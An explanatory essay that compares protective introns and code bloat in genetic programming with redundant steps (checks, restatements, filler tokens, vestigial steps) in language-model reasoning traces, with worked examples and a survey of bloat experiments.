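# Protective introns in genetic programming and redundant steps in language-model reasoning

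## What are introns, and what counts as a redundant reasoning step?

Genetic programming produces computer programs by imitating natural selection. A computer generates a population of random programs, then repeatedly tests how well each one performs a task and breeds new programs from the better ones. *Genetic Programming* (Banzhaf, Nordin and colleagues, 1998) defines it as the direct evolution of programs for inductive learning, or learning from examples. Researchers noticed early on that the programs fill up with code that does nothing, which they call introns. One explanation, the protective hypothesis, is that introns spread because they make destructive changes less likely to hit the code that works.

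Reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, has led some language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, often at greater length than the answer seems to need. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) examines one trace in which the model has the correct answer after the first of 86 steps. The excess steps resemble introns, so they might protect the answer, as inert code may protect a program. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "excess" and "protect" mean for programs and for reasoning.

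### How genetic programming works

Suppose a computer must find a formula that fits ten pairs of numbers, generated by a rule it isn't given, y = x² + x. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* (Poli, Langdon and McPhee, 2008) describes the standard procedure as a loop. The computer first creates a population of random programs from a fixed set of parts, here x, a few constants and the arithmetic operations. It runs each program on the ten inputs and converts the error into a score called fitness. It then selects parents, favouring the fitter programs. One common method is a tournament, in which the computer draws a few programs at random and picks the fittest, so a mediocre program is sometimes selected. The computer makes new programs from the parents, then repeats the scoring and selection until a program is good enough or it reaches the generation limit.

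The new programs come from mutation, which alters a random part of one parent, and from crossover, which replaces part of one parent with a part of another. Suppose the parents are x·x + 3 and (x − 1)·x. If crossover replaces the 3 with the final x of the second parent, the child is x·x + x, which fits the data perfectly. If it replaces x·x with (x − 1), the child is x − 1 + 3, which loses the squared term that made the first parent promising. The computer chooses swaps without regard to their effect on fitness, which it measures only afterwards.

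### Introns and exons

The word "intron" comes from genetics. A cell cuts introns out of its working copy of a gene before it builds a protein, and keeps the exons. In genetic programming, an intron is code whose removal would not change an evolved program's output, and an exon is code that affects the output. The short program below contains both. Its input is x, its output is y, and a, b and c are registers, which are storage slots that start at zero.

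```
1   a = x * x
2   b = a - 7
3   c = a * 9
4   if 1 > 2 then a = b + 5
5   a = a + 0 * b
6   a = a + (x - x)
7   y = a + x
```

Lines 1 and 7 are the exons, because they alone produce the output, x² + x. Line 3 stores a number that no later line reads. Line 4 is a branch that never runs, because 1 is not greater than 2. Line 5 adds a term multiplied by zero, and line 6 adds x minus x. Line 2 computes a value for b, but only lines 4 and 5 refer to b, and neither affects the output.

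Brameier (2004), in *On Linear Genetic Programming*, a thesis on line-by-line programs like this one, separates structural introns from semantic ones. A structural intron writes to a register on which the output does not depend at that point. Structural introns can be found in one backward pass, which starts at the last line with a list of needed registers containing only y. The pass keeps each line that writes to a needed register, removes that register from the list, and adds the registers the line reads. A conditional line such as line 4 may not run, so its register stays on the list. In the program above, the pass keeps every line except line 3. A semantic intron, such as line 6, writes to a register on which the output does depend but leaves the result unchanged. Finding semantic introns takes algebra as well as bookkeeping, and Brameier notes that in general one cannot be sure of finding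 them all.

That a line is removable does not make it safe to alter. Here is what single changes do to the same program:

| Change | Output afterwards |
|---|---|
| Line 2: `a - 7` becomes `a + x` | x² + x |
| Line 3: `a * 9` becomes `a * a` | x² + x |
| Line 4: `1 > 2` becomes `1 < 2` | x² + x − 2 |
| Line 5: `0` becomes `1` | 2x² + x − 7 |
| Line 6: `x - x` becomes `x + x` | x² + 3x |

As long as the other lines stay the same, nothing on the right-hand side of line 2 or line 3 can affect the program's output, so any mutation there is harmless. Line 6 can also be removed safely, but changing one symbol in it ruins the program, because the line is inert only when its parts cancel. The number of introns in a program is therefore a poor guide to how much mutation the program can tolerate.

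Brameier gives a strict and a weaker definition of an inert instruction. Under the strict definition, the instruction has no effect on the output for any possible input. Under the weaker one, it need only have no effect on the fitness cases, the examples used for testing. If those examples contain only positive numbers, the line `if x < 0 then a = 5` is inert under the weaker definition but not the strict one, because it has no effect during evolution but changes the output when the input is −3.

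Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recount in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming* that, in long enough runs, the overwhelming majority of the code turned out to be inert. Inert code still uses memory and running time. They add a caution from biology, where researchers first dismissed non-coding DNA as "junk" and later found that some of it regulates when genes switch on and off.

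### How a reasoning model writes and learns

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reasoning model repeats this many times to write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Every line of the trace, including any mistakes, becomes input for all the lines after it. The model cannot erase a mistake and can only correct it in a later line.

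*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models. The researchers gave a model called R1-Zero a template that told it to reason before answering. They sampled 16 responses to each question and used a simple rule to compare each final answer with the correct one. The model received a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is right is called an outcome reward. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between the right markers, but nothing graded the content of the reasoning.

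The training then compares each response with its siblings. If r₁ to r₁₆ are the rewards for one question, response i gets an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 responses are right and all 16 follow the format, the outcome reward alone has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when every response in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same paper calls training on checkable answers the dominant way of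 turning language models into reasoning models.

The advantage applies to the whole response, so a pointless detour in a correct response gets the same +1.73 as the calculation that produced the answer.

R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% under this training. Its responses also changed in ways the researchers had not asked for. They grew steadily longer and came to include verification, reflection and alternative approaches, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

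Researchers disagree about what the extra text contributes. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepts that reasoning models do better than ordinary language models, but says a lot of the text is not useful and can be removed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI maintains in the same article that the model reasons as a human would. Outsiders cannot settle this for the leading commercial systems because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces.

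### Four kinds of redundant step

Redundant material in a trace comes in at least four kinds: repeated checks, restated steps, filler tokens and vestigial steps. The following trace was invented to contain all four. Ana buys 6 pens at 7 euros each and pays with a 50-euro note, and the model must work out her change.

1. Let me try a smaller case first. One pen would leave 43 euros.
2. Six pens cost 6 × 7 = 42 euros.
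3. So the total price of the pens is 42 euros.
4. . . . . . . . . . .
5. The change is 50 − 42 = 8 euros.
6. Wait, let me check that. 42 + 8 = 50, so it is right.
7. Checking once more: 42 + 8 = 50. Yes.

The final answer is 8 euros. Lines 2 and 5 contain all the arithmetic that it requires.

A check is a step that re-examines an earlier step or an answer already reached. Line 6 is a check, and line 7 repeats it. Researchers disagree about whether a check like line 6 is redundant. *ATTNPO* (2026), a method for making reasoning more efficient, usually labels a verification step redundant when the reasoning up to that point is already correct. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) puts verification in its own category, separate from steps that add nothing. ATTNPO's label depends on hindsight, because the model has no answer key while it is writing. A check that finds no error is rather like the `if x <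 0` line above, which had no effect in this case but might in the next.

Line 3 is a restated step. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has a language model label the steps of correct traces, and it calls a step redundant if it restates or re-derives something already established in the trace. Solving the whole pen problem again by subtracting 7 from 50 six times would also be redundant, even though it isn't a copy of an earlier step.

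The dots in line 4 are filler tokens, meaning tokens with no content relevant to the problem. They are the most artificial part of the example, because in experiments researchers often insert the filler themselves. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), for instance, inserts dots, counting numbers or letters between a question and its answer. Filler may still have an effect, because the model performs computation at every token position. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes filler as uninformative text that nonetheless expands the computation available to the model. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether filler is inert, whereas an intron is inert by definition.

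Line 1 illustrates a vestigial step, a reasoning step that training reinforced because it accompanied reward, though the answer does not depend on it. The idea comes from *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (Biddulph, 2025), which compares reinforcement learning to evolution, which leaves useless organs behind. Trying a smaller case is sensible on hard problems. If it often appeared in successful responses, training would make it more likely in general, and it could then appear in a sum about pens. But the wording of line 1 doesn't prove that it got there this way. The categories overlap because "vestigial" describes a step's history, while the other three labels describe its content. Line 7 may well be both a repeated check and vestigial.

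Labels based on reading the text can also mislead about which steps the model uses. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) scores steps by their influence on the answer. The low-scoring steps include verification and restatement, as expected, but also explicit calculations. In many cases, changing the numbers in such a calculation leaves the final answer the same. A step that looks like an exon may therefore have no effect on the answer, and the reverse is also possible. Removing or altering a step and checking whether the answer changes is a more reliable test of redundancy.

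### Two meanings of "protect"

When researchers say that introns protect an evolved program, they mean that introns may help its useful code survive further search, in which crossover and mutation alter the program's descendants. The program doesn't need this protection when it runs, because the seven lines above compute x² + x exactly with or without the introns.

Unlike those seven lines, a reasoning trace is subject to random errors, because the model samples its tokens by chance and some of them will be wrong. Suppose line 2 had been 6 × 7 = 48. Line 5 would then give 2 euros in change, and the check in line 6 would become 48 + 2 = 50, which is true, so the check would miss the error. A check that recalculated 6 × 7 might catch it. That would protect one answer from a mistake made while the model was producing it, but it would not necessarily make the model more likely to keep its skill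 at multiplication.

Protecting a skill is a closer parallel to what introns are supposed to do than protecting an answer. Training continues after the pen problem, and each parameter update may strengthen or spoil habits the model has already acquired. To protect a habit, redundant steps in traces would have to make later updates less likely to destroy it. Testing this would require following a model through further training, whereas protection of an answer can be tested with a finished model and a set of problems.

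Do repeated checks, restated steps, filler tokens or vestigial steps protect either the current answer or the habit that produced it? If so, is the mechanism at all like the one proposed for introns?

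## How could code that does nothing protect code that works?

Crossover usually chooses which code to replace at random. If most of a program is inert, crossover will probably replace inert code, and the child will inherit the working code intact. Banzhaf and colleagues illustrate this with a small program that has fourteen introns attached. Crossover would break up the useful code at four of the eighteen possible points, so a random cut has a 78% chance of doing no harm.

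The idea seems to have come from Andrew Singleton. Langdon reports in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017) that Tackett credited Singleton with it in the doctoral thesis *Recombination, selection, and the genetic construction of computer programs* (1994). Tackett's own explanation of bloat was that useless code spreads because it happens to sit next to useful code. Angeline, in the chapter *Genetic Programming and Emergent Intelligence* (1994), was the first to connect the extra code with biological introns. Angeline thought that this code emerged naturally and protected the developing program from crossover, while other researchers regarded it as a nuisance.

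Banzhaf and colleagues say that introns have no known effect on the survival of the program that contains them, but probably have a large effect on its offspring. If two programs both compute x² + x, one with many introns and one with none, they get the same score, so on average they become parents equally often. Crossover usually ruins the children of the program without introns, so they score badly and leave few descendants. More children of the other program still compute x² + x, and they tend to inherit its introns too. Selection therefore makes introns more common, even though they don't change the fitness of the program that contains them.

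### The effective-fitness formula

Nordin and Banzhaf, in *Complexity Compression and Evolution*, turned this argument into a formula in 1995. They assume that the computer selects parents in proportion to fitness, so under selection alone a program with twice the average fitness doubles its share of the population. Crossover then destroys some of the copies. To destroy a copy, crossover has to take place, hit an exon and make the program worse. Multiplying the probabilities of these events gives the proportion of copies lost, and deducting the loss from the program's fitness gives its "effective fitness":

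```
f_e = f − p_c · f · (C_e / C_a) · p_d
```

- `f` is the program's ordinary fitness, on a scale where higher is better.
- `p_c` is the probability that the computer applies crossover to the program at all.
- `C_e / C_a` is the effective length, counting only exons, divided by the absolute length, counting everything. It stands for the chance that a crossover hits an exon.
- `p_d` is the probability that a crossover that does hit an exon makes the program worse.

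Suppose p_c is 0.9 and p_d is 0.8. A program with a fitness of 10 and no introns has an effective fitness of 10 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or 2.8. If it has 10 units of useful code and 10 of introns, its effective fitness is 6.4. With 90 units of introns, it is about 9.3. All three versions produce the same output, but the longest passes on the most working copies.

Introns can even make up for worse performance. A program with a fitness of 8, but with 90 units of introns around its 10 units of useful code, has an effective fitness of 7.4. It would become more common relative to the program that scores 10 and has 10 units of introns.

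Shortening the useful code also raises effective fitness, so Nordin and Banzhaf argue that evolution favours compact exons even while the whole program grows. This is helpful if the shorter code does the same job, but a program can also raise its effective fitness by losing code it needs. If the program with 10 exons and 10 introns lost five exons and its fitness fell from 10 to 9, its effective fitness would rise from 6.4 to about 6.8. Nordin and Banzhaf call this kind of trade undesirable in most training situations.

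### Why the inert share keeps rising

Blickle and Thiele (1994), in *Genetic Programming and Redundancy*, had reached a similar result a year earlier for programs stored as trees. In a tree, every operation or value is a node, so x·x + x has five nodes: the plus sign, the multiplication sign and three x's. Crossover replaces a node and everything below it. A tree keeps its working part if crossover passes it over, which has probability 1 − p_c, or if crossover hits a redundant part, which has probability p_c · p_r, where p_r is the redundant share of the tree. Its chance of survival is therefore at least

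```
1 − p_c + p_c · p_r
```

This agrees with Nordin and Banzhaf's formula in the case where every hit on an exon is destructive.

Blickle and Thiele also worked out what happens over many generations. Suppose two groups of trees have the same fitness, but one group is 50% redundant and the other 90%. With p_c at 0.9, their chances of surviving crossover are 55% and 91%. If the groups start equal in number and their redundancy stays constant, the more redundant trees outnumber the others by about 12 to 1 after five generations and about 150 to 1 after ten. In practice, redundancy would also rise within each group, because the more redundant trees survive more often. As redundancy rises, the average tree has to get bigger, because its working part cannot shrink below the minimum needed for its fitness.

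By the same calculation, if p_c is 0.9, only a tenth of the copies of a program without introns survive, so selection must make about ten copies for one to survive on average. Blickle and Thiele therefore recommend choosing parents in tournaments of ten, which give a rare best program about ten copies. A best program that was half redundant would need only about two copies.

In *Accurate Replication in Genetic Programming*, McPhee and Miller (1995) proved that, in certain cases, larger trees among fit programs are more likely to have children that behave exactly as they do, which raises the average size of fit programs. Some of their experiments did not produce the expected growth, and they concluded that the phenomenon is common but not universal.

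Banzhaf and colleagues point out that the effective-fitness formula sets no limit on intron growth, because another intron always lowers the share of exons a little. But the benefit shrinks as the program gets longer. For a program with 10 useful nodes, growing from 20 nodes to 100 cuts the share of exons from 50% to 10%, whereas growing from 1,000 to 5,000 cuts it from 1% to 0.2%. Banzhaf and colleagues think introns take over late in a run because better solutions are hard to find by then. Adding introns is still easy, so even a small gain in protection can matter more than the rare improvement in output.

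Researchers can create a stopping point by subtracting a penalty for length from the fitness. Nordin and Banzhaf add this penalty to their formula as the term P · C_a, where P is the penalty per unit of length. In the example above, with a fitness of 10 and 10 units of useful code, effective fitness would peak at a total length of about 85 if the penalty were 0.01 per unit, and at about 27 if it were 0.1.

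### Introns that are not safe to hit

The formula assumes that crossover within an intron does no harm. Nordin and Banzhaf reserve the term "absolute intron" for code that neither affects the output nor is sensitive to crossover, such as anything after `if 2 < 1 then`. The line `a = a + (x - x)` from the earlier seven-line program doesn't qualify because it is sensitive to crossover.

Crossover can safely replace many introns with other introns, but not with working code. How well these introns protect working code therefore depends partly on the other programs in the population. The more introns those programs contain, the more often crossover replaces one intron with another.

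An intron may also resist one kind of change but not another. When Banzhaf and colleagues raised the probability of mutation, they found many instructions that shift a number's digits to the right, which amounts to dividing it by a power of two. Mutating the inputs of such an instruction is less likely to affect fitness. When crossover was frequent, a more typical intron was an instruction that adds zero to a register, which mutation can easily turn into working code.

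The position of inert code also matters, because in a tree an inert operation may have useful code below it. In (x·x + x) + 0, for example, the top node adds zero, which does nothing, but crossover there would replace the entire formula. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore predicted that most of the growth would be inert code at the ends of branches, with nothing useful underneath.

### Fixed-number and fixed-rate variation

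Introns can dilute the damage to working code only if longer programs do not undergo proportionally more changes. Whatever the program's length, fixed-number variation makes a set number of changes, while fixed-rate variation gives each node a set chance of changing. Standard crossover is close to fixed-number variation because it picks one point in each parent, regardless of the parent's size.

Suppose a program has 10 useful nodes and the rest are absolute introns. The table compares changing one random node per program with giving each node a 1% chance of change.

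| Total nodes | One hit: chance of striking a useful node | 1% per node: average number of changes | 1% per node: chance that some useful node changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.2 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10% | 1 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.6% |

If each node has a 1% chance of being changed, the probability that all 10 useful nodes stay unchanged is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of damage. This chance is the same whatever the program's total length. Each change is less likely to hit useful code in a 1,000-node program than in a 20-node one, because more of the code is inert, but the longer program also undergoes 50 times as many changes on average, and the two effects cancel.

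Under fixed-number variation, introns protect working code by lowering each node's chance of being hit. With one hit per program, that chance is 5% in a program of 20 nodes and 1% in a program of 100. Under fixed-rate variation, each node's chance stays the same no matter how many introns are added.

Under fixed-rate variation, introns may even do harm. If each node has a 1% chance of changing, and a program has 10 useful nodes and 10 fragile intron nodes, any of which would ruin the output if it changed, the chance of damage is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Without the fragile introns, the risk is 9.6%, and halving the number of useful nodes to 5 reduces it to 4.9%. Shortening the exons therefore raises effective fitness under either kind of variation, but padding the program with introns raises it only when the number of changes is fixed.

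Banzhaf and colleagues extend the formula to mutation and other operators by adding a similar loss for each one. Each loss still uses the ratio of effective to absolute length, so the extension suits a mutation that changes one random node per program, but not one that gives every node its own 1% chance of changing. Even crossover doesn't fit the assumption of a single hit when it swaps long stretches of code, since a stretch may begin and end in introns and still contain exons.

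### Introns inserted on purpose

If introns protect useful code by attracting crossover, researchers could try to add that protection deliberately. *Explicitly Defined Introns and Destructive Crossover in Genetic Programming* (Nordin, Francone and Banzhaf, 1996) does this with "explicitly defined introns", which change the probability of crossover at each possible crossover point.

Suppose a program consists of instructions A, B, C and D, where A and B work as a pair and so do C and D. Crossover can cut the program at any of the three gaps between neighbouring instructions. If each gap is equally likely to be cut, the cut separates a pair two times out of three. If the gaps instead have weights of 1, 8 and 1, and the chance of a cut is proportional to the weight, the cut falls between B and C 80% of the time, leaving both pairs intact. The program still has four instructions and gives the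 same output, but its children are more likely to inherit pairs that work.

Nordin and colleagues call this structural protection, because it preserves useful blocks that crossover can then combine in new ways. It may therefore help evolution build better programs. Banzhaf and colleagues compare it to an account of biological introns in a textbook by James Watson and colleagues. In that account, introns spread a gene over a longer stretch of DNA, so the join is less likely to fall inside an exon when DNA recombines. Nordin and colleagues also give introns a second role, global protection, in which they shield nearly the whole program from the destructive effect of crossover. Banzhaf and colleagues say that global protection usually has a very bad effect on a run, because crossover ends up exchanging inert code and the programs stop improving.

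Nordin and colleagues reported that explicitly defined introns could improve fitness, performance on new data and computing time. These introns partly replaced the ones that emerge on their own, and in some situations the two kinds together gave better results than the emergent kind alone. But according to Banzhaf and colleagues, evolution quickly got stuck on mediocre solutions when the system could raise the crossover weights too easily. Angeline later used a version in which the weights changed only gradually, and got excellent results.

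Banzhaf and colleagues tentatively suggest that easy protection discourages improvement, because a program can gain more effective fitness from extra introns than from a better output. They also warn against trying to eliminate all destructive crossover. If no child could be worse than its parent, genetic programming would become simple hill climbing, which never takes a step down and so can get stuck on a low peak.

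## Did experiments on evolved programs confirm the protection?

The protective hypothesis claims that introns reduce the damage crossover and mutation do to working code, and that programs bloat because of this protection. The first claim is likely when each program undergoes a fixed number of changes, because adding introns lowers the chance that each change hits working code. The second could still be false, since programs might fill up with introns for some other reason and get the protection as a side effect.

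### Does more damage make programs grow faster?

If programs grow because bigger ones suffer less damage, then more damage should make them grow faster. Terence Soule and Robert Heckendorn tested this with single-node mutations in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming* (2002). A single-node mutation changes one node and leaves the rest in place, so it might turn x·x + x into x·x − x. It can ruin a program but cannot change its length. Even so, the experiments suggested that programs grow in response to this damage.

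Two rival theories of bloat don't easily explain this result. The first, drift, holds that programs get longer because most of the programs that do a given job are long. There are only a few ways to write x² + x with five nodes, but a huge number with fifty. If they all have the same fitness, a search that wanders among them will usually end up at a long one. But single-node mutations don't change how many programs of each length exist, so drift doesn't explain why programs would grow in response to them.

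The other is removal bias, a theory Soule had developed with James Foster. Suppose a tree contains an inert branch of 10 nodes. Crossover inside that branch can remove at most 10 nodes, but it can add 50 or 500 without affecting the output. Harmless crossovers therefore tend to add more code than they remove, and programs grow because the children of harmless crossovers survive best. A single-node mutation replaces one node with another, so it doesn't create this imbalance.

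This is evidence that damage drives some of the growth. It is weaker evidence that introns provide the protection, because anything else that made large trees less sensitive to a random mutation would have the same effect. Soule and Heckendorn also did not rule out removal bias as an additional cause. They found that crossover did more harm when it removed a larger branch, while the size of the inserted branch hardly mattered. Children that lose a little code and gain a lot are therefore more likely to survive, as removal bias requires.

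### Programs that differ only in their unused code

In *The Struggle for Existence*, Stevenson (2023) compared programs that execute exactly the same instructions. The programs control simulated agents that forage on a grid and reproduce by copying themselves, with occasional mutations and no crossover. Each program is a string of up to 27 letters, in which X makes the agent reproduce, M makes it move, and four other letters make it look around. Programs that keep their agents alive and fertile become common and the others die out, without Stevenson scoring them.

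In one unusual configuration, where reproduction uses none of the parent's resources, all the successful agents reproduce and die within their first turn. If a turn is two instructions long, an agent whose program begins with XM never executes the rest. In a representative run, the two-letter program XM was dominant at first. After 20,000 generations, longer programs that executed the same code appeared and quickly displaced it. The population size stayed the same, so the longer programs were no better at using the available food.

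The longer programs' advantage came from the mutation rule. On average, one birth in 30 involved a mutation at a random place in the program. A mutation that replaced or deleted an instruction always hit working code in XM, but had only a one in ten chance of doing so in a program of 20 letters. When Stevenson then gave each instruction its own chance of mutating, the longer programs lost their advantage.

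The comparison also counts against drift as an explanation. The number of long programs that begin with XM is the same under both mutation rules, so drift should have favoured them both times. However, Stevenson shows only one run under each rule, and the configuration suits introns because the agents die before the extra code can harm them. In other configurations the agents executed the extra code, which used up their limited time, and the bloated programs died out.

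### What surrounds the working code after thousands of generations

Langdon measured the protection in much bigger programs. Trees made of AND, OR, NAND and NOR operations evolved to reproduce a small logic circuit with six inputs. The population contained 500 trees, and crossover was the only source of change. In a typical run, every tree solved the problem by generation 312, but the trees kept growing. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which 111 affected the output. By generation 4,000, the largest tree had 328,723 nodes, while the working code of the whole population fitted into 721 positions near the root.

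This core was surrounded by subtrees that gave the same output for every input, which Langdon calls constants or "sacrificial" subtrees. If one input of an OR operation is always 1, for example, its output is always 1 whatever the other branch computes. A constant can also form gradually, because each operation tends to lose some information about its inputs. After enough operations, changes at the bottom of the subtree no longer affect its output. The code beneath a constant is inert, and in these trees it could be hundreds of thousands of instructions long.

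For the 500 generations after generation 312, Langdon gives averages that work out as follows:

| Where crossover changed the tree | Children per generation | Children that no longer solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Only beneath a constant | about 498 | 1.9 (0.4%) |
| Anywhere else | about 2 | 0.8 (40%) |

Crossover was about 100 times as likely to ruin a child when it missed the sacrificial code as when it hit that code. Altering much of the sacrificial code still carried some risk, because crossover beneath a constant occasionally ruined a child. But the risk was small, and there was so much of this code that crossover rarely hit anything else.

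Smaller trees had less protection. Each child gets its root, and usually most of its code, from one parent. For 90% of the damaged children, this parent was smaller than average. Damaged children never became parents, and because they tended to be small, their removal pushed up the average size. When no children were damaged, every tree had the same fitness, and the average size rose and fell almost at random.

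Langdon suggests that bloat may limit itself. In a population of 500 trees, each with a working core of about 500 nodes, crossover will hit a core less than once per generation if the trees have more than about 250,000 nodes. Selection then has hardly any damaged children to remove, and the pressure to grow disappears. For a population of 50, the limit by the same calculation is roughly 25,000 nodes. Langdon ran ten such populations for up to 100,000 generations. Some trees reached millions of nodes, but the averages fell back, and the median average size was about 42,500. This matches the predicted limit only roughly, but it is hard to reconcile with growth that never stops.

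These runs show how protection can keep trees growing after they have solved the problem. They provide less evidence about the explosive growth in the first few hundred generations, when evolution was still finding better trees and other causes of bloat may have contributed.

### What happens when introns cannot spread?

*Code Growth is Not Caused by Introns* (Luke, 2000) tested whether introns cause bloat by trying to stop inviable code from spreading. Inviable code cannot affect the output however crossover alters it, and is roughly what Nordin and Banzhaf call absolute introns. The computer marked the inviable parts of each tree and kept crossover out of them, so having more of them gave a tree no advantage. The share of inviable code fell, but the trees grew even more than before.

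Luke concludes that the usual explanation reverses cause and effect, and that growth causes the rise in inviable code. This is plausible because multiplying by zero makes everything beneath the multiplication inert, and a bigger tree has more code beneath it. But the experiment did not remove every kind of intron, and much of the growth consisted of fragile introns like x − x. Keeping crossover out of inviable code also meant that every crossover fell where a change could affect the program's output. If that made crossover more damaging, the protective hypothesis would also predict faster growth, provided some other form of protection could evolve.

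Luke (2003), in *Modification Point Depth and Genome Growth in Genetic Programming*, proposes that this other protection may come from the depth at which a program is changed. A change at the root of a tree replaces the whole program, whereas a change many levels down may alter only one small term, so it is less likely to hurt the child's chances of survival. Bigger trees have deeper nodes on average, so a random change tends to do them less harm. A deep crossover also removes a smaller branch, so the child will probably be bigger than if the crossover had happened near the root.

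As in the protective hypothesis, large trees spread under this theory because random changes harm them less, but the code that absorbs the changes need not be inert. The theory could also explain why programs grew in response to Soule and Heckendorn's mutations, since changing a single node probably matters less when the node is deep. Their experiment therefore supports protection by size more clearly than protection by introns.

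Harries and Smith (1998), in *Code Growth, Explicitly Defined Introns and Alternative Selection Schemes*, reached a less drastic conclusion than Luke. They put explicitly defined introns into trees to measure how introns behave, then disabled different forms of that behaviour one at a time. Introns did cause growth, but removing them only slowed it. They used what they learned to build a system that minimised unnecessary bloat, and also found selection and crossover methods that gave both shorter programs and better performance.

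In the late 1990s, Soule and Foster tested crossover with the damage removed instead of the introns. In one version, the computer kept a child only if it was fitter than its parents, and otherwise replaced it with a parent. Programs almost stopped growing. A second version also kept children that were exactly as fit as their parents, and programs grew substantially, though less than under ordinary crossover. Neither version let a damaged child into the population, so the growth in the second needed another explanation, which led Soule to removal bias. Luke objected that the first version proves little, because it fills the population with copies of parents and may simply have stalled evolution.

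Brameier found something similar in linear programs changed only by mutation. The programs hardly grew when the computer made the smallest possible change each time and rejected every neutral change, meaning one that left fitness the same. Adding an intron is a neutral change, so rejecting neutral changes keeps introns out regardless of any later benefit. The finding shows how introns get into a program, but not why programs with them do well.

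Introns cannot explain all code growth. Soule showed in 2002 that exons, the code with a significant effect on fitness, can also grow, although slowly. The effective-fitness formula does not explain this, since it favours shorter working code.

### Other reasons for programs to grow

Tackett rejected protection in favour of hitchhiking, the idea that useless code spreads because it sits next to useful code. One reason was an experiment with a gentler form of crossover, which made several children from each pair of parents and kept the best, so fewer damaged children entered the population. If programs grew because extra code protected them from damage, this should have slowed their growth, but they grew no less than before.

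Banzhaf and Bakurov recount that Tackett also found that growth was proportional to the strength of selection, and that programs did not bloat when fitness had no effect on selection. This does little to separate the theories, because all of them depend on selection for fitness. Without it, protection gives no advantage, hitchhiking code has no favored code to spread with, and nothing keeps the search among long programs that do the same job.

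Crossover bias is the newest of the main theories of bloat. When two trees swap branches, one loses exactly as many nodes as the other gains, so crossover leaves the average size unchanged. But repeated crossover produces many tiny trees and a few large ones. Suppose four trees have 1, 1, 10 and 28 nodes, an average of 10. The one-node trees are too small to solve the problem, so selection discards them, and the average of the remaining two is 19. The next round of crossover creates more tiny trees, which selection also discards. Banzhaf and Bakurov describe a mathematical model by Dignum and Poli in which this process causes bloat without any role for introns, whenever reasonably fit programs have some minimum size. The tree sizes in Langdon's long runs were close to the distribution expected from random crossover but differed from it significantly, apparently because even slight selection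 still had an effect.

Some growth may be useful at first. Huang, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums*, analyse linear programs mutated by adding or removing random instructions. They measure how far a program is from the best one by counting the instructions that differ. At a given distance, adding instructions is more likely to produce a better child than removing them, so selection for better output makes programs longer. This account doesn't depend on protection, but it fits the early part of a run best. Once every tree has a perfect score, as in Langdon's runs after generation 312, additions can no longer improve the output.

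Several of these processes can operate in the same run. Removal bias also depends on introns, because it needs a region where crossover can insert code harmlessly. But it makes programs grow by favouring children that gain code, whether or not that code later protects anything. Evidence that introns contribute to bloat therefore does not by itself show that protection contributes to it.

### Does removing introns help or hurt the search?

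Deleting introns should save memory and computing time, but in one experiment it also harmed the search. In *Duplication of Coding Segments in Genetic Programming*, Haynes (1996) removed the inert code from programs and put the shortened versions back in the population. This led to premature convergence, meaning the population settled on one kind of program before it had found a good solution. Haynes attributes this to the loss of the protection the introns had provided.

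Haynes then filled the space in the shortened programs with copies of their working code, and the system learned significantly faster. A duplicate can act as a backup, because crossover may destroy one copy and leave the other intact. This differs from the protection in the effective-fitness formula, where extra code helps only because crossover can hit it without doing harm.

Evolution does not seem to produce such backups readily by itself. To see whether the long-lived trees were robust because they contained several complete solutions, Langdon counted the subtrees that could solve the whole problem on their own. For several thousand generations of a typical run, there was almost exactly one per tree. Even later there were fewer than a handful, in trees of several hundred thousand nodes, so crossover was very unlikely to pick one.

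Ratle and Sebag, in *Avoiding the Bloat with Stochastic Grammar-based Genetic Programming*, report earlier observations that pruning introns in every generation significantly lowers performance. They also tested whether a search without crossover needs introns. Their system stores a probability for each rule for building formulas, generates each new population from those probabilities instead of breeding it from parents, and then raises the probabilities of the rules that the best formulas used. Ratle and Sebag reasoned that if introns were useful in themselves, the system would either produce them anyway or do much worse without them.

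The task was to discover the law for how a material stretches over time under a constant pull. Over 20 runs, the new system's formulas stayed almost the same size on average, while formulas in ordinary genetic programming shrank briefly and then grew exponentially. The better version of the new system found the exact law in 5 of the 20 runs, and even the simpler version was more efficient than an earlier system by the same researchers that used crossover. This search evidently did not need introns. But the system differed from ordinary genetic programming in too many other ways to show that the lack of crossover prevented the bloat.

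Pruning may also hurt performance for a reason other than lost protection. A later mutation or crossover can bring inert code into use, which Stevenson notes as a possible advantage of the long foraging programs. Pruning removes both this raw material and the protection, so a drop in performance does not show which loss mattered.

Introns can also make the search worse. In *A Study in Program Response and the Negative Effects of Introns*, Andre and Teller (1996) changed how a tree gives its answer. The answer is normally the value at the root, but they read it from a fixed memory location when the program finished, so any code that did not affect that location was an intron. The change improved results on some problems and not on others. They also found, contrary to what earlier research had suggested, that adding introns or just making them easier to form could seriously degrade the search.

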